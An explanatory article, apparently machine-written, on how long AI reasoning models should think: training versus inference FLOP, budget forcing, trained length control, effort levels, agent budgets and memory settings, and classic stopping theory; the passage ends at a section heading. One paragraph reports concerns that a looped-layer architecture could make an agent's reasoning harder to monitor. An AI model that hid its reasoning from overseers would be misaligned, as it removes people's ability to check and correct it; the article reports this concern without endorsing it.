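# How long should an AI system think? Inference-time compute budgets and their trade-off against training compute

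## What it costs to train a model and to let it think

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers can improve one by using more computation to train it, or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. *Training compute* is the arithmetic a developer performs once to produce the model. *Inference compute*, also called test-time compute, is the arithmetic the model performs each time somebody gives it a task. Researchers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a multiplication or addition of two numbers. How much to train a system and how long to let it work on a task depend on how much computation each requires, and two short formulas give a good first estimate of those amounts.

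### Tokens, parameters and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) converted 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using its *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards.

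The older, "dense" design uses every parameter to produce each token. Many of the largest open models now use a *mixture of experts*, in which a small routing component selects a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. *Kimi K3*, a model card from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active, because the router picks 16 of 896 experts per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, for an earlier model of this kind, that computation depends on the number of active parameters, while memory must hold all the parameters.

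Raschka's *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (2025) defines a *reasoning model* as one that solves multi-step problems by generating intermediate steps. These steps are made up of *thinking tokens*, each of which takes about as much compute to generate as a token of the answer. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of two models scored 31.7% on a student mathematics contest with thinking switched off and 94.0% in its "High" thinking mode. On a benchmark of real software repairs, its score rose only from 73.6% to 79.4%. DeepSeek trained each mode with its own length penalty, so the differences reflect training as well as length.

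The software benchmark requires an *agent*, a model that works in many steps, using tools such as a command line and responding to their output.

### Six operations to train, two to use

Write N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training text. The standard estimates are:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token read or written

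The factor of 2 arises because a neural network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Training includes this forward pass, followed by a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the inputs. It therefore adds about four operations per parameter to the forward pass's two. Kaplan and colleagues used these estimates in 2020, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still uses them.

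Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, close to Kimi K3, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, somewhat fewer than the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek's larger model. Generating each token requires 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

| | Tokens | FLOP | How many equal the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Answer of 500 tokens | 500 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 120 billion |
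| Same answer after 30,000 thinking tokens | 30,500 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 billion |

With thinking, this answer takes 61 times as much compute. The formulas also imply that, for a model of any size, training on D tokens takes as much compute as reading or writing 3 × D tokens later, which is 60 trillion tokens here.

Neither estimate includes the compute for *attention*, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, attention increases the compute per token by a fraction of L / (12 × d), where L is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. A dense model of 100 billion parameters might have 83 layers and a width of 10,000. Attention then adds about a quarter to the compute for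 30,000 tokens and doubles the compute for 120,000. Newer designs reduce this increase. At a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek's larger model needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed.

When comparing real systems, it also matters that the 6ND figure covers only the main training run on text. A reasoning model needs further training, in which it writes many attempts at problems and learns from their scores. The hardware time per FLOP can also differ. Gschwind (2025) explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that training processes all the tokens of a text at once, whereas a model in use writes its tokens one after another and uses the hardware less efficiently.

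### The cost over a model's lifetime

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two expenses together. Lifetime compute is the training compute plus the inference compute of every request the model ever receives, counting the tokens of the request as well as those of the reply. If a model handles M tasks and each takes T tokens, the sum is:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + M × (2 × N × T)

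Suppose the round-number model serves 100 million tasks a day. With 500-token answers, inference takes 1,200 days to use as much compute as the training run, which may be longer than the model stays in service. With 30,000 thinking tokens before each answer, it takes 20 days. Turning thinking on by default therefore makes inference the larger share of total compute. It also gives the developer a reason to prefer a smaller N, since N multiplies both training and inference compute. The theory of the best split between the two builds on this, but it requires the developer to forecast demand before training begins, as Sardana and colleagues acknowledge.

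### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to have the model produce a longer chain of thought. Each new token can build on everything before it, so a model can catch an error made thousands of tokens earlier and go back. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lengthening imposed by an outside procedure, such as prompting for revisions, from the "internal" kind found in reasoning models, which have learned in training when to stop.

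A system can also use compute to make independent attempts in parallel. It reads the task once and writes k answers, so the total is the compute for processing the task's tokens plus k times the compute for one answer, as in the formula that *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) adapts. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) notes that this takes less compute than one long chain of reasoning with the same total number of tokens, because attention spans shorter texts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance, and reaching 65% takes about 1,050 attempts.

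Zhang and colleagues use the term *coverage* for having a right answer somewhere among a model's attempts. Coverage helps only if the system can pick that answer out. One method is a vote, which returns the most common answer and so cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Another is a *checker*: unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a formal proof, or a second model that scores answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, reports results for both methods on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The model scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

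OpenAI's programming results show how much a model's score can depend on the checker. A version of o1 with extra programming training attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Submitting 50 of its candidate programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, while choosing them with test cases and a learned scorer earned 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's own grader did the checking. Much of the model's shortfall under the real rules therefore came from failing to recognise its good programs.

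Tree search combines depth with breadth by repeatedly generating several possible next steps, scoring the unfinished solutions and extending the most promising ones until a solution is complete. It uses compute on scoring and on branches it abandons. It also needs a checker that can judge unfinished work, whereas a vote or a unit test needs only finished answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) makes the same distinction between checking the process and checking the outcome. Raschka notes that DeepSeek listed tree search and step-by-step scoring under "unsuccessful attempts" in its report on R1, its early reasoning model, which got its gains from longer responses.

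Finally, an agent can spend compute on work with tools. DeepSeek let its models take up to 500 steps on each coding task. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, including the tools' output, a full run of the round-number model uses 500,000 tokens and 10¹⁷ FLOP, excluding attention, which is as much as a thousand short answers. Some of that compute gives the agent information it could not get by thinking, such as the error message from a program it has just run.

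### Charts with a logarithmic compute axis

Published results on inference compute nearly always appear as a chart of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. The o1 announcement of 12 September 2024 made this format familiar for language models. It plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against training compute in one panel and test-time compute in another. In both panels, the points rose in roughly a straight line.

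Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay for the research group Forethought, warned that many readers had misread such lines. A straight line on this chart means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Suppose a system gains ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 40% to 50% then takes ten times as much compute per task, and going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as much. For the answer with 30,000 thinking tokens, a thousandfold increase would mean about 30 million tokens' worth of compute.

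Ord called exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force and pointed to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Its curves also looked nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, flattening at the ends into an S because no score can pass 100%. The success formula above explains why. A problem with p = 1% takes about 100 attempts and one with p = 0.1% about 1,000, so if a benchmark holds equal numbers of problems at each of these levels of difficulty, each further batch takes ten times as many attempts as the last. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which each new problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones run out.

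Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but found little in the chart to prove it. OpenAI's results table offers stronger evidence. A vote among 64 answers from GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, scored 13.4% on AIME, far below the 74% that o1 reached with a single answer. OpenAI did not publish token counts, so the two models may not have used equal compute. The brute-force curves also assume a perfect checker, while o1's accuracy is based on a single unscreened answer, so curves with similar slopes can represent quite different abilities.

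Ord advised comparing whole *capability curves*, which plot performance over a range of compute budgets. If a new system's curve lies to the left of the old one, the new system needs less compute for the same score, by a constant factor. That is useful, but a steeper slope or a higher plateau is more valuable, because either allows scores that the old system could hardly have reached with any amount of compute. Comparing single points can mislead badly. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, its scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were far higher than o1's. But o3's low setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than a thousand times as much, at about $3,000 per puzzle. Because the two models' compute ranges didn't overlap, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from the better model.

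Whether the spending is worthwhile depends not only on the slope but also on the starting amount of compute and the value of the improvement. A tenfold increase is trivial at 10¹⁴ FLOP but not at 10²⁰, and solving one more research problem may be worth far more than gaining ten points on an exam. The two panels of the o1 chart also don't show how much thinking compute could replace a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis probably counts only the reasoning stage, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training.

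The lifetime sum leaves open two quantities that must be estimated from evidence. The first is the best value of T, or how long a model should think on one task before further tokens cost more than they are likely to gain. The user chooses T once the model exists and N and D are fixed. The second is the *exchange rate*, the extra inference compute per task needed to keep performance the same after a given cut in training compute. The developer needs it before training, to decide how to divide spending between training and use.

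## How a thinking budget is set

A *thinking budget* limits the inference compute for one task. Users and developers set it in tokens, time or money, or as a level of effort. Without a budget, a reasoning model in effect determines its own T by writing thinking tokens until it produces a special marker that ends the thinking. It then writes the answer. Changing T requires either interfering with that marker or training the model to place it earlier or later.

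### Cutting thinking off or prolonging it

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled how long a model thought by adding or blocking its end-of-thinking marker, a procedure they called *budget forcing*. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model without reasoning training, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. When the model's thinking reached the maximum length, their software appended the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model had to answer with whatever it had worked out so far. To prolong the thinking, the software blocked the marker and appended the word "Wait". In one example, the software added "Wait" after the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and the model reread the question, counted again and found three.

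The group judged methods of this kind by the share of runs that stay within the limits, the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens, and the highest accuracy at any budget. Budget forcing kept every run within its limits. It also raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is only two more correct answers on a 30-problem exam. On GPQA the score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%. The AIME gain flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

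Most of the rise in s1's accuracy came from raising the cap on its thinking length, according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). A model that normally thinks for several thousand tokens does badly when the software stops it after 500, so its accuracy climbs as the cap rises towards its natural length, even if thinking beyond that length adds nothing. Beyond that length, s1's results were erratic, improving after the fourth "Wait" and getting worse after the fifth.

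Budget rules also differ in what happens at the limit. A strict rule gives credit only to a correct response that finishes within the budget, while *answer forcing* makes the model answer when its thinking allowance runs out. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares the two rules on a small Qwen model at matched budgets. It also finds that reinforcement learning (the training on scored attempts that reasoning models receive) under one fixed budget improved accuracy within that budget but reduced the gains from longer thinking. Adding "Wait" after this training made the model use more tokens without restoring those gains. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a gentler cap. The software starts to raise the probability of the end marker near 95% of the budget and forces the marker only at the limit.

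### Training a model to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to plan for the length it had been given. They appended "Think for n tokens" to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |n − tokens written|

The reward subtracts a penalty of α = 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses the requested length. If the requested length is 2,000 tokens and the model writes 3,000, a correct answer scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a wrong one scores −0.3. A correct answer would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to score less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, so the reward gives correctness much more weight than length. But it also encourages the model to use the full requested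 length on easy problems.

A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a ceiling:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (n − tokens written) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the ceiling, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens below it and 0.2 at 1,000 tokens above it. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. The model therefore gets a higher reward for stopping early if its answer is still correct, and a correct answer slightly over the ceiling still scores higher than a wrong one.

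Both versions had only 1.5 billion parameters. The average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems and within 20 to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of task, though single responses could miss by more. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points above budget forcing, which the pair had applied to a closely related model trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens. Such a model is cut off at 512 tokens before it has finished, whereas L1 had been trained to write short solutions. L1-Max matched a model trained on similarly short contexts without length control, and often needed as little as half the tokens of the exact-length version.

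Budget forcing had a steeper slope than L1 on the logarithmic chart (0.37 against 0.24), but only because it did so poorly at small budgets. A steep slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method uses large budgets well.

L1 was trained on contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. The Korean company Naver soon applied both rewards to a wider range of lengths. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained its model with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum-length reward for about 100 more.

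### From token budgets to effort levels

Commercial products at first offered controls much like L1's prompt. Developers using Claude Sonnet 4 set a parameter called "budget_tokens" to a value such as 10,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a similar parameter, "thinkingBudget". An earlier version of Google's *Gemini thinking* lists a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a value of −1 that let the model adjust the amount to the request. Even when the developer set an explicit number, the model could overshoot or undershoot it.

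Anthropic and Google have since moved to named levels. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped the token parameter in April 2026, according to the developer blog baeseokjae, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* confirms that this model and several later ones reject requests that contain it. Google recommends levels for Gemini 3 and later models. OpenAI already used levels. The highest level in an earlier version of its *Reasoning models* was "xhigh", and GPT-5.6 added "max" above it.

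| Developer | Levels | Default | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; varies by model | medium on several current models | max_output_tokens |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | max_tokens |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high; varies by model | medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash | max_output_tokens |

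A level makes a model more or less inclined to think, but it doesn't fix a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and OpenAI's current guide likewise explains that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every level. In this approach, called *adaptive thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that in an agent's run, the first request after a new instruction typically gets most of the thinking. Requests that only process a tool's output may get none, even at the top level.

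According to the same guide, Anthropic inserts the effort level into the text that the model reads, so the control works at least partly as an instruction that the model has presumably learned to follow, as L1 learned to follow "Think for n tokens". The level affects all output tokens, including those in tool calls. At low effort, Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls. Anthropic also warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 do different amounts of thinking at the same level, so "high" does not specify a fixed amount of compute. To plot a capability curve, a researcher has to run the model at each level and take the token counts from the usage figures that the companies return with each response.

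All three companies also set a hard cap alongside the soft control, and it is cruder than the one in s1. The current version of Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a cutoff that the infrastructure enforces without changing how the model allocates its thinking. If the model reaches the cap while still thinking, generation stops, and the user may get an empty response and still be billed for the thinking tokens. OpenAI's cap can have the same result, and the company advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and output when they begin. Lowering the effort level is a safer way to save tokens because it gives the model a chance to finish.

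### Routers and parallel attempts

A company can also make the choice before the model starts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a *router* sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model, based on factors such as how difficult the message seemed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. This resembles the allocation by difficulty that Snell and colleagues tested in 2024. A router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone, so it can send a hard question to the fast model and give the user a hasty answer they didn't ask for.

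With adaptive thinking, a single model makes much of this decision and can revise its estimate as the work proceeds. Developers still build their own routers. Anthropic lists routing as a use for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and suggests that the software around an agent can add "Please think hard before responding" to planning steps and discourage thinking on routine confirmations.

Some providers also offer premium modes that spend more compute. In August 2025 Google opened Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan and described it as a mode that generates many ideas in parallel before revising or combining them. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Developers set the mode separately from the effort level, so they can combine pro with low effort or standard with maximum effort. OpenAI bills all the tokens used to produce the final answer at the model's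 normal rate. Its guide says that pro mode does more "model work" but doesn't specify whether this means parallel attempts, a longer single attempt or both, so a result from pro mode isn't evidence for parallel compute in particular.

### Limits on a whole agent run

An agent makes many requests to the model, and each request has its own output cap. With a cap of 64,000 tokens per request, an agent that makes 500 requests can still generate up to 32 million tokens. Developers therefore need limits on the run as a whole.

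The oldest and simplest way to set a thinking budget is to limit the number of turns. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* defines a turn as one round trip, in which the model asks for a tool, the software runs it and the result goes back to the model. In its example, an agent repairs a failing program in four turns. It runs the tests, reads the files, edits one and tests again, then reports success. A limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped it before the edit. Developers can also cap the cost in dollars. By default neither limit applies, and the agent continues until it judges the task complete. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time.

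A spending limit that the model can't see may waste everything spent before the limit is reached. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, asked an agent to write a market report and set a deliberately small cap of ten cents. The platform checks the cap only between requests, so it paused the agent at twelve cents. By then the agent had made 11 tool calls, mostly web searches, and hadn't started writing the report. When Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. The pause saved the work, but a user who had only ten cents would have paid for a few searches and received no report.

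Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a control meant to prevent this. The developer sets a total for the whole run, at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown, so that it can do the most important work first and sum up before the tokens run out. In the guide's example an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

- It spends 5,000 tokens on thinking and a first tool call.
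- The tool returns 2,800 tokens, and the agent spends another 4,000 on thinking and a second call.
- The second tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the agent writes a report of 6,000.

That totals 19,000 tokens and leaves 81,000. The countdown is only advice, and the model may run past it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. Anthropic therefore recommends combining it with the hard cap on each request.

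The countdown includes each token once, even though the software sends the whole conversation again with every request. In the earlier example of a 500-step run with 500,000 new tokens, the software would send about 125 million tokens in total if it repeated the full history every time. Providers reduce the computation needed by storing and reusing their calculations for text the model has already read. However, the history may outgrow the *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once, long before the run ends.

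*Compaction* lets the run continue. In OpenAI's version, the developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When the conversation crosses it, the server replaces the earlier text with a much shorter item that keeps the important facts and reasoning. The item is encrypted, so people can't read it. A token budget has to carry over when the history is shortened. Anthropic's countdown continues if its own servers do the compaction, but if the developer's software does it, that software must tell the server how many tokens are left in the budget.

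### What the agent may remember

In July 2026 OpenAI published a test that shows how much these memory settings can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing, and the score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

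OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and compacted old moves instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Under the old settings, the model had to work out the game again before every move, so most of its thinking budget went to repeating earlier reasoning.

OpenAI was testing its own model, and it gave no separate scores for the two changes. But François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted the settings as fair because they are open to all customers and weren't made for the test, as The Decoder reported, provided that testers state the settings and the cost. His organisation then ran the comparison itself on a newer model with games it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

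| Effort level | Standard harness, with notes the model chose to keep | Harness with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Low effort with full memory scored 35 points higher than maximum effort without it, and cost less. In the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With memory, the effort level hardly affected scores, though they were so close to 100% that any difference would be hard to see. Higher effort often lowered the total cost of the test, perhaps because an agent that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

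Memory helps unusually much in these games because rules learned on one level help on the next. The result doesn't carry over to a single exam question, where there is nothing to remember. For long agent runs, though, a token budget means little unless the tester also states what the agent keeps from one step to the next.

### Computation inside the network

All these controls count tokens, or something that depends on them, and assume that each token takes a fixed amount of compute. A network can also vary the compute per token. Alex Graves described an early method in 2016 under the name *adaptive computation time*. It was for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. Graves allowed several updates per item. After each update, an extra unit produced a halting value between 0 and 1, and the network moved on once these values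 added up to nearly 1. Its output was an average over the updates, weighted by the halting values. Training minimised:

prediction error + τ × (N + R)

Here N is the number of updates, R is the share of the total weight left for the last one, and N + R is summed over all the items. N changes only in whole steps, which gives training no slope to follow, so the method adjusts R, which changes smoothly. The constant τ sets how heavily training penalizes thinking time. A higher τ makes the network learn to stop sooner, but it doesn't set a limit for any particular item.

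The idea later reached the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, which normally passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. *Recursive Transformers* credits Dehghani and colleagues with an early version in 2018, the Universal Transformer, which reused the same layers and adapted the amount of computation. *Looped Transformers* defines a *looped transformer* as one that applies a block of layers several times in a single forward pass. This adds depth without more parameters, so the rule of 2 × N operations per token no longer holds. If 60 billion of the round-number model's 100 billion active parameters are in the loop and each token goes through it three times, the compute per token is 2 × (40 + 3 × 60) billion, or 440 billion FLOP instead of 200 billion.

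In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used this method, also called recurrent depth, in part of its model Astra. AI safety experts told the magazine that the method might make AI agents' reasoning harder to monitor, because work done inside the loop leaves no text to read. Raschka also discusses Nanbeige 4.2, another 2026 model that repeats its layers.

Much of the rest is conjecture. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives the number of loops as three or four, but labels this a guess based partly on a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Raschka thinks that more passes could let a model write fewer thinking tokens, but notes that a larger model would have the same effect, and treats the claim that Astra hides its reasoning as a rumour. The loop would be another kind of thinking budget if a user or the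 model could usefully increase the number of passes on a hard problem. If the number is fixed, the loop only multiplies the compute per token by a constant factor. OpenAI reports and bills Astra's reasoning in tokens, and a token count doesn't show whether the number of passes is fixed.

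## When to stop thinking, in theory

An effort level or a token cap controls how long a model thinks, but choosing a good setting requires a rule for when to stop. AI researchers worked out the basic rule in the 1980s for programs that diagnosed diseases or played games. A program should continue as long as the expected improvement in its result is worth more than the time and computation the next step uses.

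### The value of another step

*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) separates the benefit of a computation from its cost. The benefit is the expected value of the best action, such as a medical treatment, available when the computation ends. The cost includes any harm from the delay. The *net value of computation* is the gain in benefit minus the added cost.

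This rule is easiest to apply to a procedure that has a usable result whenever it is interrupted. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named such procedures *anytime algorithms* in 1988. Their approach, which Schut and Wooldridge describe in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, relies on a *performance profile*, a curve of expected quality against time. Horvitz wanted quality to rise with time without sudden jumps and converge on the best answer. Reasoning models meet these conditions only partly, since a model trained to write long solutions does badly when cut off early.

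Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked through a profile that rises quickly and then flattens. After t seconds, the net value is:

net value = 1 − e^(−r × t) − c × t

Here r is the rate at which the result improves, and c is the value lost to each second of delay. The best time to stop is when the gain from further thinking has slowed to c per second, at t = ln(r / c) / r. With r = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Once c reaches 0.1, the best thinking time is zero.

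How strongly the best time responds to cost depends on the shape of the curve. In this example, making delay ten times cheaper adds only 23 seconds. On the logarithmic charts common for reasoning models, it makes the best budget ten times as large. Suppose accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in thinking tokens. At a length of T tokens, one more token adds about 0.043 / T to the chance of a right answer. If a right answer is worth V dollars and each token costs c dollars, thinking pays until:

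T = 0.043 × V / c

At $10 per million tokens, the best length is about 4,300 tokens for an answer worth $1 and about 430,000 for one worth $100, if the line continues that far and waiting costs nothing.

### The cost of choosing a stopping point

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalized the rule in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as how much the final decision is expected to improve if the program performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The program stops when no computation has a positive value. But finding the optimal way to continue means considering every sequence of computations that might follow, which can take more work than solving the original problem.

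A common shortcut is to value each step as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald used it in an Othello program, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, although they showed that the shortcut's assumption does not hold in general. A system that uses the shortcut often stops too early. If a model has given one answer five times and another answer twice, one more attempt cannot change the majority, so the shortcut assigns that attempt no value, even though four more might change the result.

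Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that if the shortcut favours continuing, the best policy also continues, and that if it favours stopping now and in every situation that could follow, the best policy stops. They also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Individual runs can exceed this limit. Suppose a program is testing an option whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. A success followed by a failure leaves the odds where they began, so if testing was worthwhile before, it still is. In an unlucky run, this can repeat until the total cost of testing exceeds the value of the decision, even though the program made no mistake at any step.

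Horvitz and Breese's equations include a separate term for the time spent working out when to stop. A rough calculation may be enough. Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* that crude estimates of the value of information saved considerable computation with little loss in decision quality. Horvitz expected designers to do much of this analysis in advance. Reasoning models similarly learn in training when to stop, rather than solving a new optimisation problem for each question.

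### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

For independent attempts, the gain from trying again can be calculated exactly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chances of failure multiply, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives the earlier formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The next attempt matters only if the first k have failed, so it adds p × (1 − p)^k to the chance of success.

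If the user knows p, the probability that a try succeeds, past failures don't affect whether to continue. Suppose a solution is worth $100 and a try costs $1. At p = 2%, every try has an expected value of $2 and is worth making after any number of failures. At p = 0.5%, even the first try isn't worth making. Failures are a reason to stop only when p is uncertain, because then they are evidence that p is low.

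Suppose every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Hay and colleagues use this prior in one of their models, where the estimated chance after s successes in n trials is (s + 1) / (n + 2). After k failures and no successes, it is 1 / (k + 2). To derive this, average p over all its possible values, weighting each by the probability (1 − p)^k that it would have produced k failures:

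∫ p(1 − p)^k dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) ÷ 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 2)

The next try is therefore worth $100 / (k + 2), which is $8.33 after ten failures, $1.92 after 50 and exactly $1 after 98, when it is time to stop. The one-step shortcut gives the right answer here because each failure lowers the estimate, so no later try can be worth more.

Under the same prior, the probability that 98 attempts all fail is 1/99, so this policy finds a solution 99% of the time. It needs only 5.2 attempts on average, because most questions need few, and earns $93.82 per question after costs. If all the attempts must start together, the best number is nine, which cost $9, succeed 90% of the time and net $81. Checking each attempt before starting another is worth almost $13 per question, but a user with a hard question may have to wait for 98 attempts in a row.

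### Dividing a budget among questions

A user with many questions and a fixed budget should give each attempt to the question where it helps most. If attempts differ in length, the user should compare the gain per token. Under the best division, the next token is about equally valuable on every question that receives any tokens.

Suppose a user has three questions of equal value, with success chances of 50%, 10% and 1% per attempt. All attempts are the same length, and the user must decide in advance how many to make on each question.

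| Chance per attempt | Equal split of 30 attempts | Best split of 30 | Best split of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 244 |
| Expected number solved | 1.75 | 1.91 | 2.91 |

With a budget of 30 attempts, most go to the middle question, because the easy one needs few and each attempt at the hard one adds at most one percentage point to its chance of success. With 300, the easy and middle questions are almost certain to be solved, and the hard question gets four fifths of the budget. It therefore makes sense to spend more thinking on hard questions only when the budget is large enough to give them a reasonable chance of success.

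This method works when each addition of computing time helps less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives an example where it fails. A newspaper has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the best plan divides the time between two cities and saves 2.5 units of cost. With six, the best plan saves 4 units by spending all the time on the third city, where a large saving comes only after a long stretch without progress. They proved that dividing time across such profiles of savings over time is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, even if the user can predict each profile perfectly. If returns always diminish, the problem becomes tractable. A chain of thought that has no useful answer until its last step has a profile like the third city's,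 so giving every question a small allowance can waste the whole budget.

### Votes and fallible judges

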